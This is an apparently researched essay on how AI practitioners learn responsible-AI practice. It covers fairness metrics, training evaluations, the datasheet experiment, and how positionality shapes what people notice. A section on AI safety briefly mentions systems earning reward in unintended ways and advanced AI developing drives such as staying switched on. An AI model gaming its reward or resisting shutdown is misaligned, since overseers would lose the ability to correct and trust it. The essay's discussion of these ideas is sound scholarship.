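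Practitioners who look for learning material on their own may also find more of what they already know. An engineer who looks up "fairness metrics" will probably find a software toolkit, while a designer who looks up "inclusive design" will find advice on interviewing users. Each could read for a week and still not understand the other's work.

Participants also learned from colleagues, users and people affected by AI systems. The participant who remembered Lensa had a relative in the arts who spoke out against companies training models on artists' work without consent. Another learned from clinicians trying out a product. Inside companies, people set up reading groups and chat channels, and some became informal teachers while still learning. A few had to teach their managers or the company's founders.

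This kind of learning depends on who is willing to talk. One educator described team leads who shut everyone down. Product teams may hear most from their largest customers, who are not necessarily the people a system harms most. Madaio and colleagues also warn that if employees learn only from mentors who share their values, they may reproduce the way the company already works.

The study's participants were unusually interested in learning. All 16 practitioners had worked on RAI before. Of the 40 participants, 35 were in the United States, and all the researchers worked or had worked at a large technology company. Less interested employees may ignore material they already have. At the organisation Nahar and colleagues observed in 2023, a data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and completed only the part on data sources, which helped with her immediate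 task. A developer there would use the RAI assessment templates only if the company made them compulsory.

### Why company courses favour metrics and procedures

The educators Madaio and colleagues interviewed mostly taught computational and procedural content. The computational content included how to measure whether a model performs equally well for different groups and how to provoke a generative model into producing harmful output. The procedural content included how to use a toolkit, fill in a documentation template or pass the company's internal review.

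Even courses for people without technical training focused mostly on computational content. Several participants thought everyone needed to understand how AI works before learning about its harms. Courses on adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, usually taught how to run the tests but spent less time on who should run them and why. The choice of testers can matter because engineers in California may not think of the prompts that would matter to a teenager in Lagos.

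Procedural courses can help someone who has to complete a review next week, but they teach people to look for the harms that the company's policy or toolkit already covers. One educator compared this to a daily stand-up meeting, where a team can confirm that it met without asking whether the meeting achieved anything. Another found that employees at her company knew it had AI principles but could not name any.

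Many educators wanted to teach small live classes in which people could discuss examples, ask questions and disagree, but their employers wanted courses that could reach thousands of employees quickly. One educator designed an exercise that anyone could complete in 45 minutes to an hour, and another considered five-minute videos. Some no longer had time to teach at all when their companies reorganised or laid off staff.

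The demand for short, scalable courses favours technical content because technical answers are easy to mark. Software can check ten thousand engineers' calculations of how often a hiring model correctly selects qualified women, but someone has to read and judge each engineer's reasoning about whether a company should rank job applicants automatically at all. An educator with no budget for instructors will tend to set the calculation, even if she thinks the other question matters more.

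Learners added to this pressure. Many wanted exact instructions for meeting their company's requirements because they had little time to interpret general advice. Educators said they could not give such instructions, since what to do depends on the product, the people it affects and how much risk the company will accept. A course that offered exact instructions would be popular, but it might encourage people to treat the work as a checklist.

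These findings come from educators' descriptions of their courses. Madaio and colleagues did not analyse the course materials, partly because companies restrict access to them. But their account explains how a company could spend heavily on RAI training and still have employees who struggle to start a difficult conversation with a colleague or take a concern to their manager. Participants said they lacked both skills.

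### Misunderstood metrics

Practitioners still lack a firm grasp of technical content, despite the emphasis on it. In their review, Deng and colleagues found more than 120 papers reporting that practitioners, even those with RAI duties, often lacked relevant expertise and training. Interview studies published in 2021, 2022 and 2025 all found people who wanted to use fairness toolkits but did not understand the differences between common metrics.

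As a result, people sometimes misused the tools. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by a model. In a 2022 study that Deng also led, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring sensitive information such as the sex column. Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit, whether or not it suited the system, and used the results to justify the model.

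A small example shows why these mistakes are serious. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. Fifty of the men are qualified, and a model selects 40 of them plus 5 unqualified men. Twenty of the women are qualified, and the model selects 16 of them plus 4 unqualified women.

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants selected | 45% | 20% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
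| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 5% |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 89% | 80% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity, which compares the chances of qualified people in each group, because qualified men and qualified women both have an 80% chance of being selected. It does badly on disparate impact, which compares selection rates among all applicants. It selects women at 44% of the rate for men (20/45), far below the 80% that US employment regulators use as a rough threshold for concern.

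Both calculations are correct, and the company has to decide which comparison matters for this job. It could raise women's selection rate to 45% while keeping qualified women's chances at 80%, but it would have to select 29 unqualified women instead of 4. It should also ask how it decided who was qualified. If it required ten years of unbroken employment, it may have counted capable mothers as unqualified, and the equal 80% rates would not show this.

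Someone who runs all the metrics without understanding them can find support for almost any conclusion. For example, a team that wants to launch could report that qualified applicants have equal chances, while a critic of the same system could report that men are more than twice as likely to be selected. Running more metrics helps only if someone can explain what each one compares and why it is relevant.

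Deleting the sex column may not change any number in the table. If the model scores people on experience and test results and never uses the column, it will select the same 65 people. If the model does use the column, much of the same information may still be in the data when it is retrained without it. Employment gaps, part-time work and attendance at a women's college all give clues to an applicant's sex.

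Deleting the sex column can even make the results worse. Suppose that employment gaps predict poor performance among men but not among women, who more often took time off to raise children. A model that has the column can learn this difference. Without it, the model may penalize everyone's gaps equally and might then select fewer than 16 of the 20 qualified women. The law may still give the company good reason to keep sex out of its hiring decisions. But if the company also deletes the information from its test data, nobody can calculate the table to check the results.

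Deng and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which practitioners lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that published results reveal little about any individual. Technical staff often struggled to explain fairness test results to managers, while people trained in law, ethics or design struggled to turn a policy into instructions that engineers could follow.

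Generative AI has widened the gaps. A hiring model has few possible outputs, so an engineer can count how often it selects women. A chatbot can write an unlimited number of answers about women, and it may be unclear which are unfair or even which groups they affect. In studies published in 2023 and 2024, designers and policy officers found generative systems more opaque than earlier models that sorted people into categories.

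### The case for teaching fairness as engineering

Some educators defend the technical approach despite their doubts about it. One taught an exercise in which students removed gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. She worried students would conclude that linear algebra can solve gender bias, but she thought that without this kind of training they probably would not care about the subject at all. Another presented fairness as an optimisation problem because engineers already knew how to work on such problems.

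The hiring example supports part of this defence. People need to know what equal opportunity and disparate impact measure to choose sensibly between them, and an engineer who has done the arithmetic may start to ask why only 20 of the women counted as qualified. But she may also stop at the arithmetic. Madaio and colleagues think that technical framing leads people to treat the social questions as somebody else's job, and they recommend using case studies to teach the technical and social questions together.

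One compromise would be to teach the social questions within a subject that engineers already respect. According to Deng and colleagues, several software engineering papers propose adding fairness and transparency to requirements engineering, where students learn to define what a system must do and for whom. A student who has to write down who will use a hiring model and whom it will reject could encounter these questions before choosing a metric.

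The educators' defence is a prediction about what engineers would do without technical training. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on a related question. About 400 programmers, most in a machine learning bootcamp and the rest freelancers, built models to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of information found on a job application. The researchers then tested the models on 20,000 other people.

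One group of programmers received representative training data. The other three received data that left out some kinds of people more than others, a common problem in hiring records. Of these three, one received no help, one received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one received the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for the people left out.

The reminder made the predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Programmers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and they produced worse models than programmers who received only the reminder. The representative data helped most, partly because programmers who had it worked longer on their models.

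This result suggests that a document on the company intranet is unlikely to fix the problem. It is weaker evidence against technical courses, because reading a paper during an assignment differs from practising with an instructor. The benefit for those who understood the paper is also uncertain. Cowgill and colleagues randomised only who received it, so the people who understood it may already have been better programmers.

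### What evaluations of training measure

Most evaluations of ethics teaching look at students' opinions instead of the systems they build, so they can't show whether the teaching changes how students work. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes an early programme at Harvard that added ethics modules to computer science courses. Its pilot survey asked students whether the guest lecture was interesting and relevant, and whether it helped them think more clearly. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* cites results from 2019 in which 85% of students agreed that the ethics lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues.

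Later studies measured students' confidence in dealing with ethical problems. One from 2023, cited in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, found that a first module reliably raised scores on a survey of attitudes and confidence, but extra modules in the same semester did not make students feel more capable. Scores fell between semesters and returned to their earlier level when students took new modules. If the same is true of employees, a company would do better to repeat short training each year than to hold one long course. But the students' confidence, like that of the IAPP's respondents, may not match their performance.

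In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to offer group discussion without an instructor for every group. Forty-five science and engineering undergraduates spent about 75 minutes per session discussing a technology with several AI participants, each with a different ethical outlook, while another AI moderated. The students listed the people the technology might affect, wrote reviews from those people's points of view, and then looked for problems and solutions.

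After the session, the students rated their own ethical sensitivity, the ability to notice and work out ethical issues, much higher than before. The standardised gains were 1.43 and 1.28, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. But the students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, and the ratings came from a single session. The study suggests that discussion can be offered widely with few resources, which would address the main obstacle for the educators who wanted to teach that way. A comparison with groups led by a human instructor would show what, if anything, students lose without one.

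In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants who read vivid "sticky stories" spent an average of 16.6 minutes on the task, against 8.3 for those who read ordinary ones. That is about double, although the paper's introduction gives a tenfold increase. Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the 29 participants whether they had changed anything in their work, and nine replied. Several of the six who had read the vivid stories described specific changes, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. The three who had read ordinary stories reported vaguer plans or no change. People who had made changes were probably more likely to answer, and nobody checked the replies against the systems the participants had built.

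## How training and job role affect what people notice

A course can raise people's confidence without changing what they notice at work, so researchers need a way to measure noticing itself. Since the 1980s, they have done this in nursing, accounting and other professions by studying ethical sensitivity. In a chapter of *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020), Boyd and her adviser, Katie Shilton, adapted the idea to technology teams. The chapter became a paper in 2021, as did Boyd's experiment on whether a document about a dataset helps engineers notice ethical problems.

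### Measuring ethical sensitivity

Boyd and Shilton divide ethical sensitivity into three activities:

- *Recognition* is the moment when someone doing a technical task sees that it also raises an ethical question.
- *Particularization* means working out the details, such as who could suffer, how badly, and what the options are. People may do this by reading a policy, asking a colleague or thinking about their own values.
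- *Judgment* is deciding what to do.

Many researchers study recognition alone. Boyd and Shilton add judgment because they want to connect what designers think with what they build. The activities can overlap, since someone who has half decided on a solution may go back to look for more facts.

The engineer at the hypothetical hiring company might recognise that it is unfair to mark down everyone with an employment gap. If she then assumes that deleting the sex column will fix this, she has recognised the problem but particularized it badly. A survey that measured only whether she saw an ethical issue would not detect this mistake.

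Boyd and Shilton reviewed 108 studies from 1985 to 2020. The most common way to measure how well people recognize ethical issues was to give them a written scenario and count the issues they named. Some researchers also recorded how soon people mentioned one. Counting is a crude measure because someone who lists six trivial objections scores higher than someone who names only the one flaw that should stop a launch.

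Asking people directly about ethics prompts them to look for ethical problems. Some interviewers therefore use a "funnel", starting with general questions about the task and leaving the ethical question until last. This lets them distinguish people who notice a problem unaided from those who notice it only when asked.

Boyd and Shilton treat ethical sensitivity as a skill that people and teams can develop, while most of the 108 studies treated it as a fixed trait. They cite earlier work suggesting that this skill is held back when workers see a situation as purely technical, or when they are so certain of the right answer that they stop looking.

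### The datasheet experiment

A datasheet describes a dataset, including how its creators collected it, who or what it contains, and which uses it suits. In July 2020 Boyd tested whether a datasheet helps people notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. Her 23 participants worked with machine learning or were studying it, and had 3.5 years of experience on average.

She gave each of them a request from a fictional chain of jewellery shops, which wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras and later to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. She also supplied 171 photographs of faces as a sample of the training data, chosen so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people, which could make the software less accurate for everyone else. The request also raised problems of privacy and of punishing people for crimes they had not committed.

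Boyd gave a datasheet to 11 of the 23 participants, chosen at random. Everyone spent about 25 minutes exploring the material while thinking aloud, then had a funnel interview. The table shows when each person first mentioned an ethical issue.

| First mention | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| During the task, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
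| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

64% of the people with a datasheet raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those without. The difference is large, but the groups were small. If datasheets had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 22% of the time (Fisher's exact test). A study would need roughly 40 to 50 people in each group to have a good chance of confirming an effect this large.

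Details of the sessions make it more plausible that the datasheets had an effect. Four of the seven people in the datasheet group first mentioned an issue while reading the datasheet. The other three did so while looking at the request or the photographs, which everyone had. Those same materials prompted four people in the other group. The one participant who never raised an issue had a datasheet but did not open it.

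However, some readers may have simply repeated the datasheet's warnings that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented. A datasheet that only described how the photographs were collected would be a harder test, and a more realistic one, because a dataset's creators may not have noticed its problems themselves.

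The interviews suggest that many participants could see ethical issues but did not raise them while they worked. All but one of the 23 named at least one issue by the end. One participant jokingly dismissed several parts of the datasheet as irrelevant to the task, then began to feel uncomfortable after reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. Boyd suggests that companies could ask engineers about ethical problems, at irregular intervals so that answering "no" doesn't become a habit.

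People who noticed the same problem also understood it differently. One participant worried that police might be called to a shop, mistake an innocent customer's wallet for a gun and shoot. Another thought false alarms mattered less than missed thieves. To correct the racial imbalance, one participant planned to darken the skin of white people in the existing photographs. Engineers often alter training images to make a dataset more varied, so this was a natural idea for an engineer. Another participant considered it too, but realised that facial features also differ.

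The timing may have made these concerns unusually prominent. Boyd ran the sessions during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were constantly in the news.

Every participant came from machine learning, so the experiment can't compare the effects of their training with those of other training. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) gives a reason to make that comparison. It describes computer vision as lacking a documented culture of reflecting on its own values, unlike social computing and technology ethics.

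### The same data in different jobs

Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews about anti-trafficking systems allow an informal comparison between jobs. One participant, identified only as N, came from an organisation that built a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. N assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder and saw data that could identify someone as a danger. The chatbot therefore has no user accounts, does not collect internet addresses and includes a quick-exit button.

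E gathers intelligence from the dark web and public sources. Unlike N, who feared exposing a victim, E feared missing one and saw such data as a way to find victims. E thought of privacy mainly as a duty to protect data already collected, and considered human rights violations a good enough reason to use whatever data would help.

A, another investigator, had little to say when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that investigative work gives people no established way to think about this concern. That is possible, but A may also have been cautious about discussing it with a researcher.

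A person's current job only partly explains what they notice. K also built tools for police and border agencies, but had an academic background and raised concerns that A and E did not. K worried about biased training data and questioned giving priority only to women and children, because men could then never count as highly vulnerable. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people were more likely to question their own assumptions if they had worked in several settings or had regular contact with those affected.

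F's experience is closer to direct evidence that training affects what people notice. F worked in civil society before gaining more technical expertise, and afterwards recognised gaps in that earlier work that F had missed at the time. This is one person's recollection, but it compares the same person before and after learning something new.

Technical people can notice harms that those closer to victims overlook. B's team considered adding photographs to a screening tool to help its users tell apart workers with similar names. Frontline practitioners supported the idea, but the development team rejected it because of the risk to workers. B had trained in computer science and done fieldwork, and the team had time to consult the workers who would use the tool.

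Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose participants mainly for the variety of their organisations and projects. The importance of professional history emerged only during the analysis, so the sample was not set up to separate the effects of education and employer.

### How AI professionals understand AI

*Method, Mind, and Morality* covers a wider range of work. The researchers interviewed 44 people, 13 of them in both 2021 and 2023, and looked for "frames", the shared ways of interpreting a complicated subject that make some parts of it stand out. They found three main debates:

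- whether developers should build AI from rules written by experts or let it learn from large amounts of data;
- whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker;
- whether to slow its development down or speed it up.

The way people think about AI can keep them from noticing a whole class of problems. One participant, whom the researchers call Edward, described AI as a collection of methods with no moral component, and concluded that AI had nothing to do with sustainability. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to check how much energy a model uses.

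The interviews contain some signs that training and seniority affect what people notice. Pradeep said that new graduates were used to carefully prepared academic datasets and focused on improving a model's performance by another 1% or so. Diana, whose expertise was in older computational methods, noticed that many models had failed during the COVID-19 pandemic because they relied on correlations. She complained that people had lost interest in experiments and causal models. Senior participants also tended to worry that their skills were going out of date, while junior ones were more excited by the pace of change.

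But people with similar jobs often disagreed. Some developers blamed biased results on the data, while another, Manish, thought developers should not use the data as an excuse. Opinions also changed with events. Concern about the pace of AI became more common after the release of ChatGPT and similar systems.

The study was not designed to compare professions. It included only one lawyer and one designer, and most of the managers had previously held another of the jobs on the list. There is fairly good evidence that how people frame a problem affects what they notice, but much weaker evidence that a particular profession leads people to a particular frame.

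### AI ethics and AI safety

The division between AI ethics and AI safety is probably the best-known case of experts worrying about different risks from the same technology. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can challenge. AI safety researchers focus on systems that may behave in ways their developers did not intend, especially very capable future systems that people might be unable to control.

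*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces these priorities to different intellectual traditions. AI safety drew on philosophical work about superintelligence by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The central argument of AI safety is that an uncontrollable AI could cause human extinction, so researchers have to solve the problem of control before anyone builds one. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these concerns into technical questions, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward in an unintended way.

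AI ethics drew on applied ethics, critical theory and social studies of technology. Its researchers argue that AI systems learn from unequal societies and can spread that inequality on a large scale. They therefore ask whose values a system serves and look for remedies in regulation and in giving affected people a say in design. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also describes attention to affected communities as distinctive of the field.

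The two approaches might interpret the fault in the earlier hiring model differently. A safety researcher could describe it as a badly chosen objective, since the company wanted good employees but trained the model to imitate its past decisions. An ethics researcher could describe it as the automation of the company's past treatment of mothers. The first description suggests finding a better training target, while the second raises the question of whether the company should rank applicants this way at all. Both are accurate, and a company that heard only one would have an incomplete account of the fault.

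Each community also objects to the other's priorities. Critics of AI safety argue that speculation about future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI harms now. This objection holds only if the two kinds of work compete for the same resources, which researchers could check using data on funding and hiring. Critics of AI ethics argue that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to act on. That is sometimes true, but some remedies are specific and don't require changing the model. For example, a company could let every rejected job applicant appeal to a human recruiter.

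#### How separate the two communities are

Roytburg and Miller measured the division between safety and ethics researchers by examining who writes papers together. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, then classified the papers and their authors by keywords. Authors counted as "pure safety" if their papers contained only safety terms, and as "mixed" if their papers contained both safety and ethics terms. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

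That figure makes the separation look sharper than it is. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own side. These figures are consistent with the overall 83.1% only if the calculation left out mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side.

Another measure shows a smaller gap. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected through at most five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the researchers' labels at random. The communities are therefore more separate than expected by chance, but far from isolated. The keywords also reflect what people write about rather than which community they identify with.

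*Studying People to Study AI* reports that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found four ways researchers respond to the division between the two communities: confrontation, disengagement, peaceful coexistence in separate areas, and critical attempts to connect the fields.

#### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He asked how well they knew certain ideas and how much they agreed with statements about risk. The survey took place between June 2024 and February 2025.

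Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of intelligent agents with different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

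Safety researchers also had quite different opinions from the others. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
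| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety column represents very few people. The published percentages are consistent with eight safety researchers, and the averages with seven. Most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and their views on how far away AGI is may well have changed since.

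The survey had no separate group for AI ethics, and its questions measured concern about one kind of harm. Some respondents who were sceptical of rogue AI worried about other harms. One thought the most pressing risk was companies using AI unethically, and another pointed to slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Respondents like these would look unconcerned in parts of the table but might do well on Boyd's jewellery shop task.

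### Training or selection

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research. In his survey, 41% of people who knew little about scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off an AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. The relationship is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

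Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but about half (51%) agreed with the idea behind it, that advanced AI systems would develop drives such as self-preservation.

Field's survey included a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and he found no significant difference between the readings. Only 87 people finished that part of the survey, about 22 per group. The result is evidence against a large effect from a few minutes of reading, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a degree or five years in a job.

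The datasheet experiment had a more encouraging result than Field's, perhaps because it is much easier to draw someone's attention to a problem than to change how much they think it matters. Boyd gave people information about the data in front of them and recorded what they mentioned, while Field gave people general arguments and recorded whether they changed their minds.

Some evidence suggests that longer training has an effect. Boyd cites research by Erin Cech, who found that engineering students became less engaged with questions of social welfare during college. This change came after they had chosen engineering, so their choice of subject can't be the whole explanation. But students change for many reasons in four years, and a fair test would need to compare them with similar students in other subjects.

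There is evidence for selection too. The early practitioners in techUK's account often noticed a problem before they had the job, so at least part of their ability to notice predated it. Both explanations are probably partly true, and interviews with people already in their jobs cannot show how much each contributes.

The clearest way to find out how training affects what people notice would be to assign course places by lottery. Suppose 200 suitable people apply for 100 places on an AI ethics course, and the organisers choose among them at random. A year later, researchers could give all 200 the same unfamiliar system and compare the problems the two groups find. Since everyone wanted to take the course and chance decided who got in, a difference between the groups would be due to the course. This would show how the course affects people who want to take it, who may learn more from it than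 employees whose manager sends them.

To measure selection, researchers could test students in their first week at university on which problems they notice, then see which fields they enter later. If future safety researchers already notice different problems at 18, their training can't be the reason. To measure the effect of job role, a company could use the rotations that many graduate trainees do, randomly assigning who starts in the legal department and who starts in engineering, and testing everyone before and after each placement.

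All these designs need a fair way to score the answers. If fairness researchers choose the problems hidden in the test system, people trained in AI ethics will probably look the most observant, and problems chosen by safety researchers would favour their colleagues. The system should therefore contain problems chosen by people from several fields, including some who would use it or be subject to its decisions. Scorers should not know who gave each answer, and they should give credit for real problems that nobody planted.

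## How life experience and country affect what people notice

People also bring experience to their work from outside their training and jobs. At the hypothetical hiring company, an engineer who once spent three years at home with small children might see the problem with employment gaps at once, because employers had turned her down over her own. A colleague with the same degree and job might see only a pattern in the data.

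Researchers call the effect of a person's social position and experience on what they see and how they interpret it positionality. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to feminist philosophy and standpoint theory, which hold that knowledge depends partly on the knower's place in society and that people at the margins are believed less than they should be. Positionality differs from bias, which is a deviation from some standard. Everyone has a position, including people who consider themselves neutral. *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity* (Cambo and Gergle, 2022) brought the idea to data science because data scientists make many discretionary choices that often go unrecognised.

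For RAI work, positionality suggests the hypothesis that people who have experienced a harm recognise it sooner than people who haven't. In a 2018 study summarised on the University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity + Algorithms* page, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people, three of them technology designers, about software that infers a person's gender from images, video or sound. The interviewees strongly disliked it. They doubted that software could recognise something so subjective, and worried about privacy and the harm it does when it gets someone's gender wrong. These findings fit the hypothesis, but the researchers asked about the technology directly and interviewed only transgender people, so the study can't show who would have noticed these problems first.

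### Ethical concerns among software practitioners

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, compared practitioners from different backgrounds. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to survey 217 people who worked on all kinds of software, not only AI. The first round, in August 2024, was open to anyone with software experience. In the second, in January 2025, they sought out women, people of colour and people from the Global South to balance the sample.

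The survey defined an ethical concern as anything about the software that could harm users or society, and listed 16 kinds, such as discrimination and addiction. Asked about their employer's software, about 57% of respondents (123 people) reported at least some concern, though only 18 reported "several ethical issues".

Olson and colleagues compared groups with rank tests, which check whether one group's answers tend to be higher than another's. Answers differed significantly by sex, gender, nationality, country of residence, socioeconomic status and years of experience. They conclude that marginalised practitioners report more ethical concerns. Their abstract includes people of colour and disabled people in this conclusion, but they list no significant difference by race or disability for this question.

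The sample makes it hard to tell which of these characteristics matters. It contained 63 white men and 69 Black women, but only 14 Black men and 7 white women. Nearly all the white men came from the Global North, and most of the Black women came from the Global South. Of all the respondents, 72 were South African. Comparing men with women in this survey therefore largely means comparing white men in richer countries with Black women in Africa.

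The respondents worked for more than 100 companies, and nobody inspected the software, so those who reported more problems may be more observant or may simply work for companies with more problems. Training is another possible explanation. Women were more likely than men to say that their employer had discussed ethical issues when they joined, as were Black respondents compared with white respondents.

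The researchers asked the 123 people who had reported problems what they could do about them. About 61% felt their employer valued their opinions on ethical issues, while 25% said they could rarely or never intervene. Women and Black respondents were more likely than men and white respondents to feel valued. Women shared their views with senior colleagues more often, and Black and South Asian respondents more often said their feedback had influenced the product. The ability to intervene differed by nationality and country of residence, but the researchers report no significant difference by sex or race alone.

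This is surprising, since one would expect marginalised employees to have less influence. Olson and colleagues think the South African respondents may explain it. They point to Ubuntu, a philosophy that roots a person's identity in their responsibilities to the community, and to South African corporate governance rules, under which companies consider employees and communities as well as shareholders, but they measured neither. Women in the Global South and women in the Global North did give different answers about how often their feedback influenced the product, which suggests that country matters.

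Another, simpler explanation is that many of these respondents may not have been in a minority at work, since most South Africans are Black. Their answers are weak evidence about the experience of a Black woman on a mostly white team in California.

### What practitioners and the public value

What people notice may depend partly on what they care about. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked three groups of people in the United States which ethical values they prioritized for responsible AI.

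| Group | Respondents | Left after attention checks | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 743 | 516 | Through a survey company that matched the sample to the US census |
| Crowdworkers | 755 | 607 | Through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks |
| AI practitioners | 175 | 140 | 156 through Twitter, 19 through mailing lists at a large technology company |

Respondents first chose the five values they considered most important from a list of 12. They then rated how important particular values were for particular systems, such as one that predicts whether a bank's customers will repay their loans. Finally, they chose between conflicting values, such as fairness and performance.

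Among the public, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers mostly agreed with the public. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. But when they rated values one at a time, practitioners scored most of them, including fairness, lower than the public did. These results are compatible because a practitioner can rank fairness above most other values and still give it a lower score than the public does.

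Women rated all seven values in the second task higher than men did, and Black respondents rated privacy, safety, performance and fairness higher than white respondents did. Only 40% of the practitioners were women and 2.2% were Black, compared with 52% and 15% of the public. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that these demographic differences explain about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Because only three of the 140 practitioners were Black, the finding about Black respondents describes the public and crowdworkers and provides almost no evidence about Black practitioners.

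People who said they had experienced discrimination did not rate fairness as more important than others did, which counts against a simple version of the exposure hypothesis. They were more likely to choose fairness over privacy, but not over performance. Political views were a better predictor, since liberal respondents were more likely to choose fairness over both. About 52% of practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public. The researchers estimate that this gap explains 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness.

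This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the survey measured what people value rather than what they notice. A woman who has faced discrimination might care no more about fairness than her colleagues and still be the first to spot an unfair rule. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) also points out that the survey gives little evidence about why people chose as they did. A better test would use an unprompted task, like the one Boyd used to measure ethical sensitivity, and compare people who have experienced the harm hidden in it with people who haven't.

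### Why later surveys rank fairness lower

Deng and colleagues found that fairness and transparency ranked lower in two later surveys, one by Pant and colleagues (2024) and one by Olson and colleagues. Practitioners in those surveys ranked concerns such as safety, accountability and accessibility higher. Differences in how the researchers recruited respondents and worded their questions could explain this.

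Most of the practitioners Jakesch and colleagues surveyed had answered an open call on Twitter. People who followed AI researchers there had probably seen a lot of debate about biased algorithms, and those who cared about it had more reason to answer. Olson and colleagues paid participants who worked on any kind of software. Someone who builds accounting software may have little reason to think about fairness between groups, but may well hear from a blind customer who can't use the product.

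The political make-up of a sample probably matters less. Liberal respondents were about 10 percentage points more likely than conservatives to put fairness in their top five, so doubling the share of liberals from 26% to 52% would raise the share of people who choose it by less than 3 points. That would rarely move fairness far up a ranking.

The questions also differed, because Olson and colleagues asked which problems the employer's software had rather than which values mattered most. A developer could consider fairness the most important value but report no fairness problem because her company's software makes no decisions about people. When respondents described problems in their own words, privacy accounted for about a quarter of the coded answers, accessibility for 12%, accountability for 11% and transparency for 8%.

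The survey results are less consistent than they seem, even on whether people put privacy first. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, the public chose safety most often, and practitioners stood out for choosing fairness. Privacy did best when respondents had to choose between it and performance or fairness.

### How a worker's assumptions enter an AI system

People's positions can affect a product even when nobody thinks they are making an ethical decision. Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024), in *Products of Positionality*, studied how tech workers shape the identity concepts, such as gender, that computer vision systems use. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, studied the people who collect and label the images. According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, this research shows that creators' positions become part of what they make.

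A hypothetical company that wants software to sort photographs by gender shows how this can happen:

1. A product manager decides what the software should recognise. She has never had reason to doubt that "man" and "woman" cover everyone, so she asks for those two categories.
2. An engineer writes instructions for labelling the photographs. He tells the labellers to go by hair, clothes and facial features, because that is how he would do it.
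3. Data collectors look for clear examples of men and women. They leave out people whose gender they find hard to guess.
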